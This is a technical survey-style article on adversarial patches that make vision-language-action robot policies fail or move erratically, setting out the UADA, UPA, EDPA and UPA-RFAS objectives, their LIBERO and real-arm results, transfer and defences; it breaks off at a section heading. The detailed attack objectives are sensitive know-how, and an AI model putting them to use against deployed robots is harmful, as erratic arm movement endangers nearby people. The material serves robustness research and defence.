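# Adversarial patches that make vision-language-action robot policies fail tasks or freeze

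## Robot policies, their cameras and adversarial patches

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, such as a printed square, that replaces part of the camera image and is optimized to cause errors in a neural network. Since 2024, researchers have placed such patches in a robot's view and counted how often the policy still completes its task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) drove an open policy to a 100% failure rate on simulated tasks in one of the earliest studies, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Later attacks work on newer policies and other cameras, and some freeze the arm.

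### From image to movement

A VLA policy runs in a loop. A camera photographs the workspace, and the network receives the picture and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", then outputs an action. The arm carries out the action, and the camera takes the next picture. The loop repeats, often for several hundred steps, until the arm finishes the task or time runs out.

OpenVLA, the policy that Wang's group attacked, has 7 billion parameters and public weights. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), it receives a single image and the instruction at each step, with no history. A patch that stays in view therefore appears in every image the policy receives, and the policy can't use earlier clean frames to correct for it.

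A small error at one step also changes the next image, and over a long task the deviation can grow, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. Policies are poor at getting back on course. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trace this to the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations and contains little about recovering from a dropped object or a missed grasp. An attack may therefore succeed without controlling the arm throughout, if it pushes the arm into a situation that the demonstrations never covered.

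The action itself is usually a list of seven numbers:

A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The first three of the action's seven numbers move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, relative to its current position. The next three rotate it about those axes, and the last opens or closes the fingers. Each number controls one degree of freedom (DoF). An error in ΔPz, the movement along the z axis, can make the fingers miss a cup as the gripper comes down on it, even if the other six numbers are right.

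Policies differ in how they produce actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each degree of freedom between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. It replaces the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model at the core of the policy, with one token for each bin. The policy outputs an action the way a language model outputs text, one token after another, with seven tokens per step. Each bin is about 0.008 wide on a scale normalized to run from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that an attack that only shifts the prediction to a neighbouring bin changes the token but barely changes the movement.

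π0 and its successor π0.5 have no such bins. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how π0 adds a separate network, the action expert, to a pretrained vision-language model. The action expert starts from random noise and denoises it, by a method called flow matching, into a short sequence of continuous actions, an action chunk. An attack built on the probabilities of 256 bins has no direct counterpart here, because the action expert outputs no such probabilities. The name needs some care, though. A variant called π0-FAST drops the action expert and outputs discrete tokens one by one, so a result on π0-FAST is not a result on π0.

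OpenVLA-OFT falls between the two designs. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) retrained OpenVLA to predict eight steps of continuous actions in a single pass, by direct regression and without denoising. In their simulated tests, the arm carried out all eight steps before the network received another image, so 280 steps would use 35 images instead of 280. A patch therefore has fewer chances to interfere, but each one can affect eight movements. It is hard to predict from the design alone whether this makes the policy more or less vulnerable.

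The number of cameras matters as much as the output format. OpenVLA takes one image from a fixed third-person camera, which watches the workspace and the arm from outside. π0, π0.5 and the full version of OpenVLA-OFT add a wrist camera, mounted near the gripper, whose view changes as the arm moves. A patch that only one camera can capture leaves the other image intact. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on the third-person image alone, which averaged 95.3% success without attack, compared with 97.1% for the full version. An attack on "OpenVLA-OFT" could therefore target a policy with one camera or two.

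| Policy | Camera images | Action output | Average success on LIBERO without attack | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | third-person | seven tokens per step, 256 bins per DoF | 76.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| π0 | third-person and wrist | continuous chunk, denoised from noise | 94.2% | Kim and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | third-person and wrist | continuous chunk of eight steps, direct regression | 97.1% | Kim and colleagues |
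| π0.5 | third-person and wrist | continuous chunk, denoised from noise | 97.0%, with doubled time limits | Landeg and Tambe |

### LIBERO and its time limits

The success rates in the table come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most patch attacks also use. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark's 130 tasks to study how robots learn one task after another. Work on VLA policies normally uses forty of them, in four suites of ten. All ten Spatial tasks ask the arm to put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in the scene that differ only in position. Each Object task has a different object to pick up and place. In Goal, the objects and layout stay the same while the required outcome changes. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, requires several manipulations in each task and is the hardest. The original OpenVLA succeeds in 53.7% of attempts there, compared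 with 88.4% on Object. The usual protocol runs each task fifty times, for 500 attempts per suite.

Each task has a formal goal condition, for instance that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. An attempt succeeds as soon as the simulator finds the condition true, and fails if that has not happened by the step limit. An arm that stands still therefore gets the same score as one that swings out of the picture or finishes a second too late. Action freezing, in which the policy keeps outputting no action or a null action, counts as an ordinary task failure unless researchers also record the arm's movements.

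The step limit for test runs varies. Liu and Zhu's group set it at 600 for all tasks. In recent papers, the limit for the Spatial suite ranges from 220 steps in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) to 560 in Landeg and Tambe's tests, with 280 in *ELMO* (2026) and 400 in *MiniWAM* (2026). At the simulator's default rate of 20 steps per second, that range is 11 to 28 simulated seconds.

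A tight step limit can make a patch that merely slows the arm count as a full success for the attacker. Wang and colleagues set the limit at the length of the longest demonstration in each suite's training data. The default limits in LeRobot, a widely used robotics code library, are just above that length, with as few as 15 steps to spare on Long. Without an attack, few failures seem to come from running out of time, since success on Long rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points when Landeg and Tambe doubled the limits. This may not hold under attack, because the patch that causes the delay stays in view.

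### What an adversarial patch is

Let x be the camera image, p the pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. The policy then receives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image is untouched. Inside it nothing of the original remains, and the attacker may choose any colours at all. The limit on the attacker is area. OpenVLA works with images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch that covers 5% of the image is a square of about 50 by 50.

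In the older kind of adversarial image, x′ = x + δ, where δ may change every pixel but none by more than a small amount ε. The result can look identical to the original. Applying such a change to a robot's whole view usually requires tampering with the image after the camera has captured it, whereas a patch can be an object in the room. Many patch experiments are nevertheless digital, with software pasting the pattern into the simulated image at a fixed spot. With a real printed patch, the mask, which marks the pixels the patch covers, depends on where the camera, patch and arm are. If the camera is fixed and the patch lies on the table, the mask hardly changes except when the arm passes in front. In a wrist camera's view, the patch shifts, grows and may leave the frame.

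The idea goes back to image classifiers. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimized a single pattern to make networks output the label "toaster". In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay beside the fruit. The objective was

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

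Here A pastes patch p into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. Averaging over many images, locations and transformations makes the patch universal, meaning that one fixed pattern works across scenes. Attacks on robots use the same scheme but replace the label with a quantity that depends on the robot's action or on the network's internal features. Brown's attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed for a chosen wrong answer, while much of the work on robots is untargeted and seeks only failure or deviation.

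Optimizing a patch in this way requires gradients, which require access to the network. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's weights and black-box otherwise. One black-box method is to optimize a patch on other models and transfer it to the target. Brown and colleagues, for example, optimized a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. Another method, which *PatchCleanser* (2021) mentions among earlier attacks, replaces gradients with reinforcement learning, using trial and error on the model's responses.

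Robot experiments often fall between white-box and black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues optimized patches on the OpenVLA version fine-tuned for the Long suite, then tested them on the versions for Spatial, Object and Goal. These versions have different weights but share a base model, so transferring a patch between them is much easier than transferring it to π0. White-box access is a plausible assumption for OpenVLA, because anyone can download the weights, but less so for a company's privately fine-tuned copy.

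### Counting failures

The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the policy does not complete the task. It includes attempts that would have failed without a patch. Even with no patch, the original OpenVLA fails in 23.5% of attempts on average over the four suites, and in 46.3% on Long.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, a term with two common meanings. The absolute rate is the share of all attempts that fail under attack, so it equals the failure rate. The relative rate includes only the attempts that the policy solves without the attack, and is the share of those that fail under attack. Suppose a policy solves 50 of 100 attempts without a patch, roughly OpenVLA's level on Long, and only 40 of those same 50 with a patch in view. The absolute rate is 60%, and the relative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A patch with no effect would have an absolute rate of 50% and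 a relative rate of 0%.

The relative version is harder to calculate because some policies involve randomness, so an attempt that failed without the patch may succeed with it. Researchers can pair attempts by starting position, which LIBERO's fixed initial states allow, or divide the two success rates, and the two methods can give different answers. The choice between the relative and absolute versions can change the result a great deal for a policy like OpenVLA, but they almost coincide for one that succeeds in 97% of attempts without the patch. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate above 43% over 100 trials with a real arm but do not define the term. Because neither rate measures how far the arm strayed, they also added an action-level measure, the normalized action discrepancy.

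Any of these rates can still mislead if the patch causes failures just by covering part of the image or by adding a pattern, even a meaningless one, that was absent from the policy's training data. A random patch control measures this effect with an unoptimized patch of the same size in the same place. The comparison is familiar from work on classifiers, where *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) reports accuracy under both optimized and random patches.

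Wang and colleagues tested patches of random noise as a control. OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 23.5% to 28.3%, but the effect was uneven. The noise patch barely changed the failure rate on Goal tasks (20.8% to 21.0%) but nearly doubled it on Spatial tasks (15.3% to 28.8%), with a wide spread between tasks. The group placed the patches where they hid neither the objects nor the robot, so a blocked view is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

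The clean figures in this comparison match the success rates published in *OpenVLA* to the decimal, and 15.3% cannot come from 500 attempts, which only yield multiples of 0.2 points. The group probably reused the published baseline instead of rerunning it alongside the patches. The small gaps on Goal and Long may therefore be due only to chance or a different set-up, since the standard error is about two points for 500 attempts at a failure rate near 50%. The 13.5-point gap on Spatial is much harder to explain this way, so an optimized patch tested there should have to exceed 28.8%, not 15.3%.

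## Patches that push OpenVLA's actions far from the correct ones

Wang and colleagues released their attack on OpenVLA as a preprint in November 2024 and published the final version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe this work as the first systematic study of patches against VLA policies. Several later groups have used the attack as their baseline.

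The group optimized a universal patch much as Brown and colleagues had done for image classifiers, averaging over many images and over random rotations and shears. The objective, the quantity that the optimization pushes up or down, was new. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the answer is wrong, but a robot arm can get its action slightly wrong and still pick up a cup.

### Why a wrong bin is not enough

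OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each of seven degrees of freedom, so an attacker can treat it as seven classifiers. The simplest attack lowers the probability of the correct bin until another bin overtakes it. Wang and colleagues tested this misclassification attack, which they call UMA, as a baseline. Its weakness, at least in theory, is that it counts all 255 wrong bins as equally good, however close they are to the correct one.

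Suppose the correct movement along x at some step is 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a patch shifts the output up by one bin, the movement becomes about 0.308, and the gripper ends up almost exactly where it should. The policy chooses its next action from a new camera image that shows the gripper's true position, so errors this small may never add up to a large one. If the patch instead shifts the output to −1, about 166 bins away, the arm moves backwards as fast as the action range allows.

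### UADA: aiming for the far end of the range

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) makes the distance between the output and the correct action part of the objective. For each attacked degree of freedom i, let yᵢ be the correct action and let the allowed range run from minᵢ to maxᵢ. UADA first finds the end of the range that is farther from the correct action:

tᵢ = minᵢ if yᵢ − minᵢ > maxᵢ − yᵢ, otherwise tᵢ = maxᵢ

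A correct action of 0.3 is 1.3 away from −1 and 0.7 away from 1, so t is −1. For a correct action of −0.3, t would be 1.

The optimizer then needs a way to tell whether a small change to the patch brings the output closer to t. The action that OpenVLA executes is no help here, because it comes from the single most probable bin. A tiny change to the patch shifts all the probabilities a little but hardly ever changes which bin is on top, so the gradient of the executed action is zero almost everywhere. UADA uses a probability-weighted average over all the bins instead, a "soft" action:

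sᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that the policy gives to bin j for degree of freedom i, and vⱼ is the movement that bin j stands for. Every probability now contributes smoothly. The patch should minimize the squared distance between the soft action and the far end, averaged over the training images:

L_UADA = E[ Σᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)² ]

The soft action only approximates the arm's movement, which is set by the most probable bin. If the policy is certain of 0.3, the squared distance to −1 is 1.69. If a patch then moves 49% of the probability to the bin at −1, the soft action drops to about −0.34 and the squared distance to 0.44, a 74% improvement in the loss. But the bin at 0.3 still holds 51%, so the arm still makes the correct movement. The attack changes the movement only when another bin becomes the most probable.

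In an earlier preprint version of UADA, Wang and colleagues rewarded any distance between the soft and the correct action, in either direction. They measured the distance as a share of the largest possible distance and minimized the inverse of that share. This loss flattens out quickly as the share grows. Raising the share from 10% to 20% lowers the loss from 10 to 5, but raising it from 60% to 70% lowers it only from 1.67 to 1.43. The squared distance in the final version keeps rewarding progress for longer, and it always pulls the soft action towards the end of the action range where the largest error is possible.

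### UPA: turning the movement around

UADA handles each degree of freedom separately. The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) takes the three translations together, as an arrow in space that shows where the gripper should go next. Let y be the correct arrow and a the arrow under attack. The patch should minimize

L_UPA = E[ α · (a · y) / (‖a‖ ‖y‖) + β / ‖a − y‖ ]

where α and β set the relative weight of the two terms. The α term contains the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The β term shrinks as the tips of the arrows move apart.

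Each term measures something the other doesn't. If the correct movement is 0.3 along x, attacked movements of −0.3 and 0.9 are both 0.6 away from it, so the distance term scores them equally, even though 0.9 only overshoots in the right direction. Their cosines are −1 and 1, so the cosine term strongly favors the reversal. The cosine term alone would score a reversal the same at any size, even one too small to matter. UPA ignores rotation and the gripper, and its cosine becomes unstable when the correct movement is very short, for instance while the arm holds still to close its fingers.

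### Measuring the deviation

The normalized action discrepancy (NAD) is the distance from the correct action as a share of the largest distance possible:

NAD = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − yᵢ| / dᵢ, where dᵢ = max(yᵢ − minᵢ, maxᵢ − yᵢ)

and n is the number of attacked degrees of freedom. Take the correct value 0.3 again, with a range from −1 to 1. The farthest bound is −1, so d is 1.3. If the patch changes the output to −0.5, the action is off by 0.8, and NAD is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. A slip into the neighbouring bin scores 0.6%. An output of 1, the near end of the range, scores 54%.

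Because d depends on the correct action, the same error can get different scores. An error of 0.8 counts as 80% when the arm should not move along the axis, but as only 40% when it should move at full speed. NAD also measures only the degrees of freedom under attack. Because each of OpenVLA's seven tokens depends on the ones before it, a wrong x value may disturb the other six numbers without affecting the score.

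### Results on LIBERO

In simulation, software pasted a patch over 5% of the image, at one fixed spot per suite, for 500 attempts in each suite. Xu and colleagues later repeated the attacks on OpenVLA independently, also with 500 attempts per suite, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Condition (OpenVLA, LIBERO) | Failure rate, Wang and colleagues | Failure rate, Xu and colleagues |
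|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Random noise patch | 28.3% | 46.7% |
| UMA | 99.5 to 99.8% | not tested |
| UADA | 100% | 97.4% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 97.4% |

In Wang's tests, UADA made every attempt fail, including those in the three suites whose fine-tuned policies the group had not used to optimize the patch. UMA, a simple baseline that ignores how far an action is from the correct one, left between 4 and 10 successes in 2,000 attempts. UPA did worse than UMA. The failure rates for UADA and UMA are too close to 100% to show whether UADA is better.

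UADA and UMA can still differ in NAD. For patches that attack only the first degree of freedom, movement along x, Wang and colleagues report an NAD of 21.0% for UADA and 14.1% for UMA. In the preprint, UMA's NAD is also 14.1% but UADA's is only 18.1%, so the revised loss probably explains the increase.

These results weaken part of the case for UADA. An NAD of 14.1% corresponds to an average shift of roughly 18 to 36 bins, depending on the correct value, so plain misclassification did not get stuck in the neighbouring bins. Its objective allows that to happen, but the problem seems not to have mattered for task failure with OpenVLA and patches of this size. UADA's advantage is that it causes larger deviations, which Wang and colleagues value because larger robot actions usually mean more violent movement and so more danger to people nearby. Neither NAD nor the failure rate measures collisions,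 so the added danger is an inference.

An average of 21.0% is also modest for an attack that aims for 100%. This is probably because UADA's target moves to the opposite end of the action range when the correct movement changes direction. The same fixed patch has to push the arm backwards in one frame and forwards in another, so its effect has to depend on the rest of the scene.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that a fixed target is easier to hit. Besides the untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues trained patches to force a chosen value, mostly zero, which suppresses movement along one axis. They also tried targets of 1 and −1 along x, and the outputs were on average within 0.132 and 0.107 of those targets. If those distances use the same scale from −1 to 1, changing a correct 0.3 to roughly −0.89 would give an NAD of 92%. Yet these patches caused fewer failures, 78.4% and 74.2%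 on average. An arm that moved at full speed along x at every step could hardly finish any LIBERO task, so the patch can't have controlled the arm all the time in the quarter or so of attempts that succeeded. The small average distances may come from recorded training images, where no earlier error has moved the arm. NAD calls for the same caution because it needs a known correct action for comparison.

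Xu's group independently confirmed the main result but found UADA and UPA almost identical, at 97.4% each, so the ten-point gap between them in Wang's tests may not be a property of the two objectives. Wang's final paper also gives two UPA scores for the same settings, 89.7% in the main text and 93.4% in the supplement. The 93.4% equals the average of the four suite results in the preprint (100%, 83.4%, 93.4% and 96.7%), so Wang's group probably updated the main text but not the supplement.

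The two studies differ most on the control, a patch of random noise. In Xu's run it raised the average failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, and the rate on the Long suite from 48.1% to 74.9%. Wang's average with random noise was 28.3%. Placement may explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues concede that their patches may sometimes cover important objects, which Wang's group took care to avoid. Optimized patches raise the failure rate about 51 percentage points above random noise on Xu's figures, compared with 72 on Wang's. In both studies, OpenVLA almost never succeeds with an optimized patch.

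An attacker using UADA or UPA needs the parameters of the entire policy, including the large language model at its core, because the loss depends on the final action tokens. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that optimizing one UADA patch for the Spatial suite takes about 15 hours on a single H100 GPU. The attacker only has to do this once because the patch is universal. The patches are highly visible, and some resemble the joints of a robot arm.

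A patch can be easy to see and still hard to filter out. Wang and colleagues processed the camera image with four standard defences (JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, median blur and added noise) and found that the attack still worked against most of them. This is unsurprising, because these filters work best against faint changes spread over individual pixels, and a patch has bold shapes and can use any colour.

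### Patches made from real images, tested in simulation

Wang and colleagues divide their results into "simulation" and "physical", where "physical" refers to the source of the images used to optimize the patches. In the physical setup, they optimized patches on the general OpenVLA model with BridgeData V2, a set of 60,096 recordings of real robots in 24 environments. They then tested these patches in the same LIBERO simulator as before, without a real robot.

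The setup is nonetheless a harder test of transfer, because the patch has to work on a policy with different weights and in simulated scenes that look very different from the recordings. In the final version, UADA still reaches a 100% failure rate and UPA 70.7%. The table shows the preprint's much lower figures for the same kind of patch, also averaged over the four suites.

| Patch made from BridgeData V2 (preprint results) | Attacked movement | NAD | Failure rate in LIBERO |
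|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | x | 26.7% | 71.2% |
| UMA | x, y and z | 23.8% | 58.5% |
| UADA | x | 31.9% | 52.7% |
| UADA | x, y and z | 26.4% | 57.0% |
| UPA | x, y and z | 26.9% | 60.9% |

UADA thus gained more than 40 points between the two versions. The new loss and a simpler test could both have contributed. The group tested nine patch positions per suite for the preprint, up to three pixels from a base point, but only one fixed position for the final paper. UPA kept its loss and gained only about ten points, so the new loss probably explains most of UADA's gain. These transfer figures depend heavily on such details, and nobody appears to have independently reproduced the 100%.

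In the preprint's results, a higher NAD did not mean more failures. The patch with the largest deviation, UADA on x at 31.9%, caused the fewest. All five of these patches had a higher NAD than any of the preprint's simulation patches, which reached at most 18.1%, yet they caused far fewer failures. The most likely reason is that NAD was measured on the policy and images used to make the patch, while the failures happened on another policy in another setting. NAD can rank objectives on the source model, but it poorly predicts a patch's effect elsewhere.

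### The test on a real arm

Wang and colleagues also tested a UADA patch on a UR10e, an industrial arm, fitted with a two-finger gripper. The policy's only camera was an ordinary webcam, fixed in a third-person position at about shoulder view. The attack success rate of just over 43% comes from 100 trials with this arm. When the attack worked, the arm moved erratically, as it had in simulation.

The main paper describes grasping, placing and manipulating objects, while the supplement lists four instructions: put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put a carrot into a bowl and flip a pot upright. These may be the same trials grouped in two ways. The supplement also partly clarifies what "attack success" means. The group kept only tasks that the policy could do without the patch, and calls the 43% an average task failure rate. That is close to a relative rate, and would be exactly a relative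 rate if the policy never failed those tasks by chance.

With 100 trials, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 33% and 53%. The lack of a control is a bigger problem, because Wang and colleagues report no UR10e trials with an unoptimized pattern of the same size. If such a pattern did as much harm on the real arm as noise did in the two simulated studies (5 and 21 percentage points), it would account for roughly one-ninth to one-half of the 43%.

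This result is lower than the simulated 100%, as one would expect. A digital patch has exactly the colours the optimizer chose and stays at the same pixels in every frame, while lighting, viewing angle and the camera sensor all change how a real one appears. Random rotation and shear during optimization prepare a patch for changes of angle, but not for the effects of lighting or the sensor. In the preprint, the group compared the 43% with a simulated rate of 85.9%, but that figure came from UADA's best suite.

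### Other policies

Wang and colleagues tested patches on the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA and, in the supplement, on LLaRA, a VLA policy from a different family. They pasted eight patches made on OpenVLA, four from simulated data and four from real data, into the top left corner of LLaRA's images. They ran this black-box attack in VIMA, another simulated benchmark, at four levels of difficulty.

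| VIMA level | LLaRA's failure rate without a patch | Range over the eight patches |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10.0% | 12.7 to 16.3% |
| L2 | 11.9% | 16.5 to 27.2% |
| L3 | 20.8% | 26.2 to 29.2% |
| L4 | 66.2% | 67.5 to 76.4% |

Every patch raised the failure rate at every level, by between 1.3 and 15.3 points. Wang and colleagues describe the increases as significant, but their table has no random patch for comparison. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the group's own noise patch had raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 13.5 points. Most of the increases on LLaRA are well below that, so the mere presence of a strange coloured square could explain them. The objectives don't separate either: UMA produced the highest failure rate at two levels and UADA at the other two. (In three of the four cases, the text of the supplement credits the highest value to a different patch than the table does.)

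*VLA-Hijack* (2026) recreated Wang and colleagues' targeted patches on OpenVLA's Spatial version and tested them on twelve fine-tuned policies. With two of these patches, one aimed at movement along x and one at the gripper, the Spatial version failed in 99.4% and 98.0% of attempts. On the other three OpenVLA versions, the failure rates ranged from 40.6% to 82.4%, much lower than the near-total failure Wang and colleagues had seen with untargeted patches made on the Long version. On two other VLA policies, UniVLA and CronusVLA, the rates were between 4.6% and 29.0%. These figures include attempts that would have failed without any patch, so the effect of the patches themselves was smaller.

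## Patches that corrupt the policy's visual features

UADA and UPA score a patch by the action that OpenVLA outputs, which ties both attacks to OpenVLA's way of encoding actions. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which instead targets the vectors that the policy computes from the camera image, much earlier in the network and before it computes a movement. EDPA therefore also applies to policies such as π0, which have no action tokens.

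### What EDPA optimizes

A VLA policy cuts the camera image into small square tiles, and its visual encoder turns each tile into an embedding, a vector that represents what the tile shows. The policy also looks up an embedding for each token of the instruction. A language model then turns both sets of embeddings into the information that determines the action. EDPA needs only the weights that produce the embeddings, so the attacker can ignore the language model, the action format and the robot.

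Let p₁ to p_N be the tile embeddings of a clean image, p′₁ to p′_N those of the same image with a patch in it, and w₁ to w_M the embeddings of the instruction's tokens. Xu's group searches for the universal patch that maximizes a weighted sum of two losses. The contrastive loss moves the tile embeddings away from their clean versions:

L_patch = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

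where cos is the cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction works like a matching test. Compare the clean embedding of tile i with every tile embedding from the patched image, and work out what share of the total falls on the tile's own counterpart. If the share is 0.9, the tile's loss is about 0.1. If the patch has scrambled the embeddings so badly that the share is only 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

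A patch covering 5% of the image touches only a few tiles, so most of this loss comes from tiles outside the patch. The patch can still change their embeddings because the encoder mixes information between tiles.

The alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between the image and the instruction:

L_align = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

Suppose a tile that shows a bowl has a similarity of 0.3 with the word "bowl". A patch that lowers this to 0.1 scores the same as one that raises it to 0.5, because the loss rewards any change. The attacker doesn't choose what the policy will get wrong. (In the October 2025 preprint, each of the two formulas stands under the other's heading.)

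Xu and colleagues added the contrastive loss because some VLA policies make poor use of the link between image and instruction. In their tests with different weightings, only the results for π0 fit this reasoning, as it failed more often when the contrastive loss got more weight. On OpenVLA either loss was enough by itself, and on OpenVLA-OFT the weighting made little difference.

The group calls EDPA model-agnostic, which fairly describes the method, but generating each patch still requires the weights of a particular encoder. An attacker needs the target policy's encoder to get the full effect.

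### EDPA with one camera and with two

Xu and colleagues tested EDPA the same way as UADA and UPA. The table averages their results over the four suites. For the last column, they optimized the patch on the general base model from which the tested policy was fine-tuned.

| Failure rate on LIBERO | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA, tested policy's encoder | EDPA, base model's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
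| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

Under EDPA, OpenVLA failed all 6,000 attempts across the four suites. Its failure rate was about 53 percentage points higher than with random noise, compared with 51 for UADA and UPA, so EDPA is at least as effective with less access to the model. These results can't show whether EDPA is the stronger attack, because OpenVLA is too easy a target.

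Xu's group mapped OpenVLA's attention, the weights that set how much each instruction token draws on each part of the image. On clean images, attention fell on the robot's arm and the important objects. A noise patch in the top left corner barely changed the maps, but an EDPA patch in the same corner attracted most of the attention in both the first and last layers. The maps cover only a few sampled tokens, so they don't show how common this effect is. They also don't explain why noise was harmful in the main tests.

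With two cameras, EDPA raised the failure rate by 62.0 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 31.4 points on π0. Xu's group made a separate patch for each camera and pasted it into that camera's image, which no single physical object could reproduce. They list this setup as a limitation that may have weakened the attack, since they could not optimize one patch for both views. It more likely strengthened the attack, because each camera always had a patch in view that was made for it.

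The π0 baseline is also weak. Xu's group measured a 40.8% failure rate on the Long suite without any patch, so their copy of π0 or their test conditions must differ from those behind the 94.2% average success that Kim and colleagues report. The failure rate on Long was 51.9% with noise and 70.7% with EDPA.

The last column of the table matters most for privately fine-tuned policies. Patches made using only the base model are much less effective. On OpenVLA they still cause 28 points more failures than noise does, but on π0 the margin is less than five points.

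The patches lose less effectiveness when the tasks change than when the model's weights change. Xu and colleagues also optimized patches on images from the Spatial suite alone and tested them on the other three suites. OpenVLA again failed every time. π0 failed in 48.3% of attempts on average, compared with 51.5% for patches made on the matching suite. OpenVLA-OFT's average failure rate dropped from 73.2% to 55.1%, so the group's description of this transfer as comparable to a full white-box attack doesn't hold for that model.

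Wang, Xu and Li (2026), a different group from both Xu's and the one that built UADA, repeated part of this work in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They optimized EDPA patches on Spatial images only and ran 100 attempts per suite. OpenVLA succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in any suite. π0 failed in 28% of Spatial attempts, close to the 29.8% that Xu's group had found. But it failed in 5% of Object attempts and 6% of Goal attempts, about as often as without a patch, whereas Xu's Spatial patches had raised its failure rate to 30.3% and 42.7%. The two groups may have used different copies of π0 or pasted the patches differently into the wrist image. EDPA's effect on π0 outside the suite used to make the patch remains uncertain.

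Xu and colleagues defended against EDPA by retraining OpenVLA's encoder to give clean and patched images similar embeddings, which cut the average failure rate under the attack from 100% to 65.8%.

### UPA-RFAS, a patch built for transfer

EDPA's drop from 100% to 75% on OpenVLA, and the near disappearance of its effect on π0, show how much a patch can depend on the exact weights it was optimized on. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack for cases where the attacker lacks the target's weights. The attack, UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics), optimizes its patch on one public policy, the surrogate. UPA-RFAS is unrelated to UPA. The final version of the paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026.

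UPA-RFAS's feature objective has two terms. The first rewards large changes in the surrogate's visual features, measured as the sum of the absolute changes the patch causes. The second is a contrastive loss of the same form as EDPA's, but it matches each image with its patched version among the other patched images in the batch, whereas EDPA matches tiles within one image. Lu and colleagues argue that this term controls the direction of the change, and that some directions carry over from one policy to another.

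Their argument for transfer starts from a measurement. They fitted a linear map A from the surrogate's features to the target's and found that it explains about 65% of the variation. If the map is a good description, a change Δz in the surrogate's features must cause a change Δg in the target's features of at least

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector, and ε limits how much the part of the target's features that A misses can change. If Δz has length 10, σ_min is 0.5 and ε is 2, the target's features must move by at least 3. If σ_min is 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, which does not guarantee any movement.

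The inequality is correct, but it is hard to know whether it is informative about real policies. Lu and colleagues report no value for σ_min or ε. Their other measurement shows that the best-aligned directions of the two feature spaces match almost perfectly, but the bound depends on the worst-aligned one. The map also fails to capture a third of the variation. Even if a patch is guaranteed to change the features, the policy may not fail, since it may still choose nearly the same movement.

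Two further objectives use the surrogate's language model, which EDPA does not. Patch Attention Dominance compares the attention maps with and without the patch. It rewards extra attention from the most influential instruction tokens to the patch and penalizes extra attention to other parts of the image. Patch Semantic Misalignment moves the patch's features towards the embeddings of common robot phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and away from the embedding of the current instruction.

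The optimization also has an inner loop. Before each round of updates to the patch, the algorithm adds an almost invisible change to the training image that weakens the patch's effect, then updates the patch to overcome that change. This is meant to imitate a surrogate model with some training against attacks, because research on image classifiers has found that attacks made on such models transfer better to other models.

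### Strong transfer to OpenVLA-OFT, weak transfer to π0

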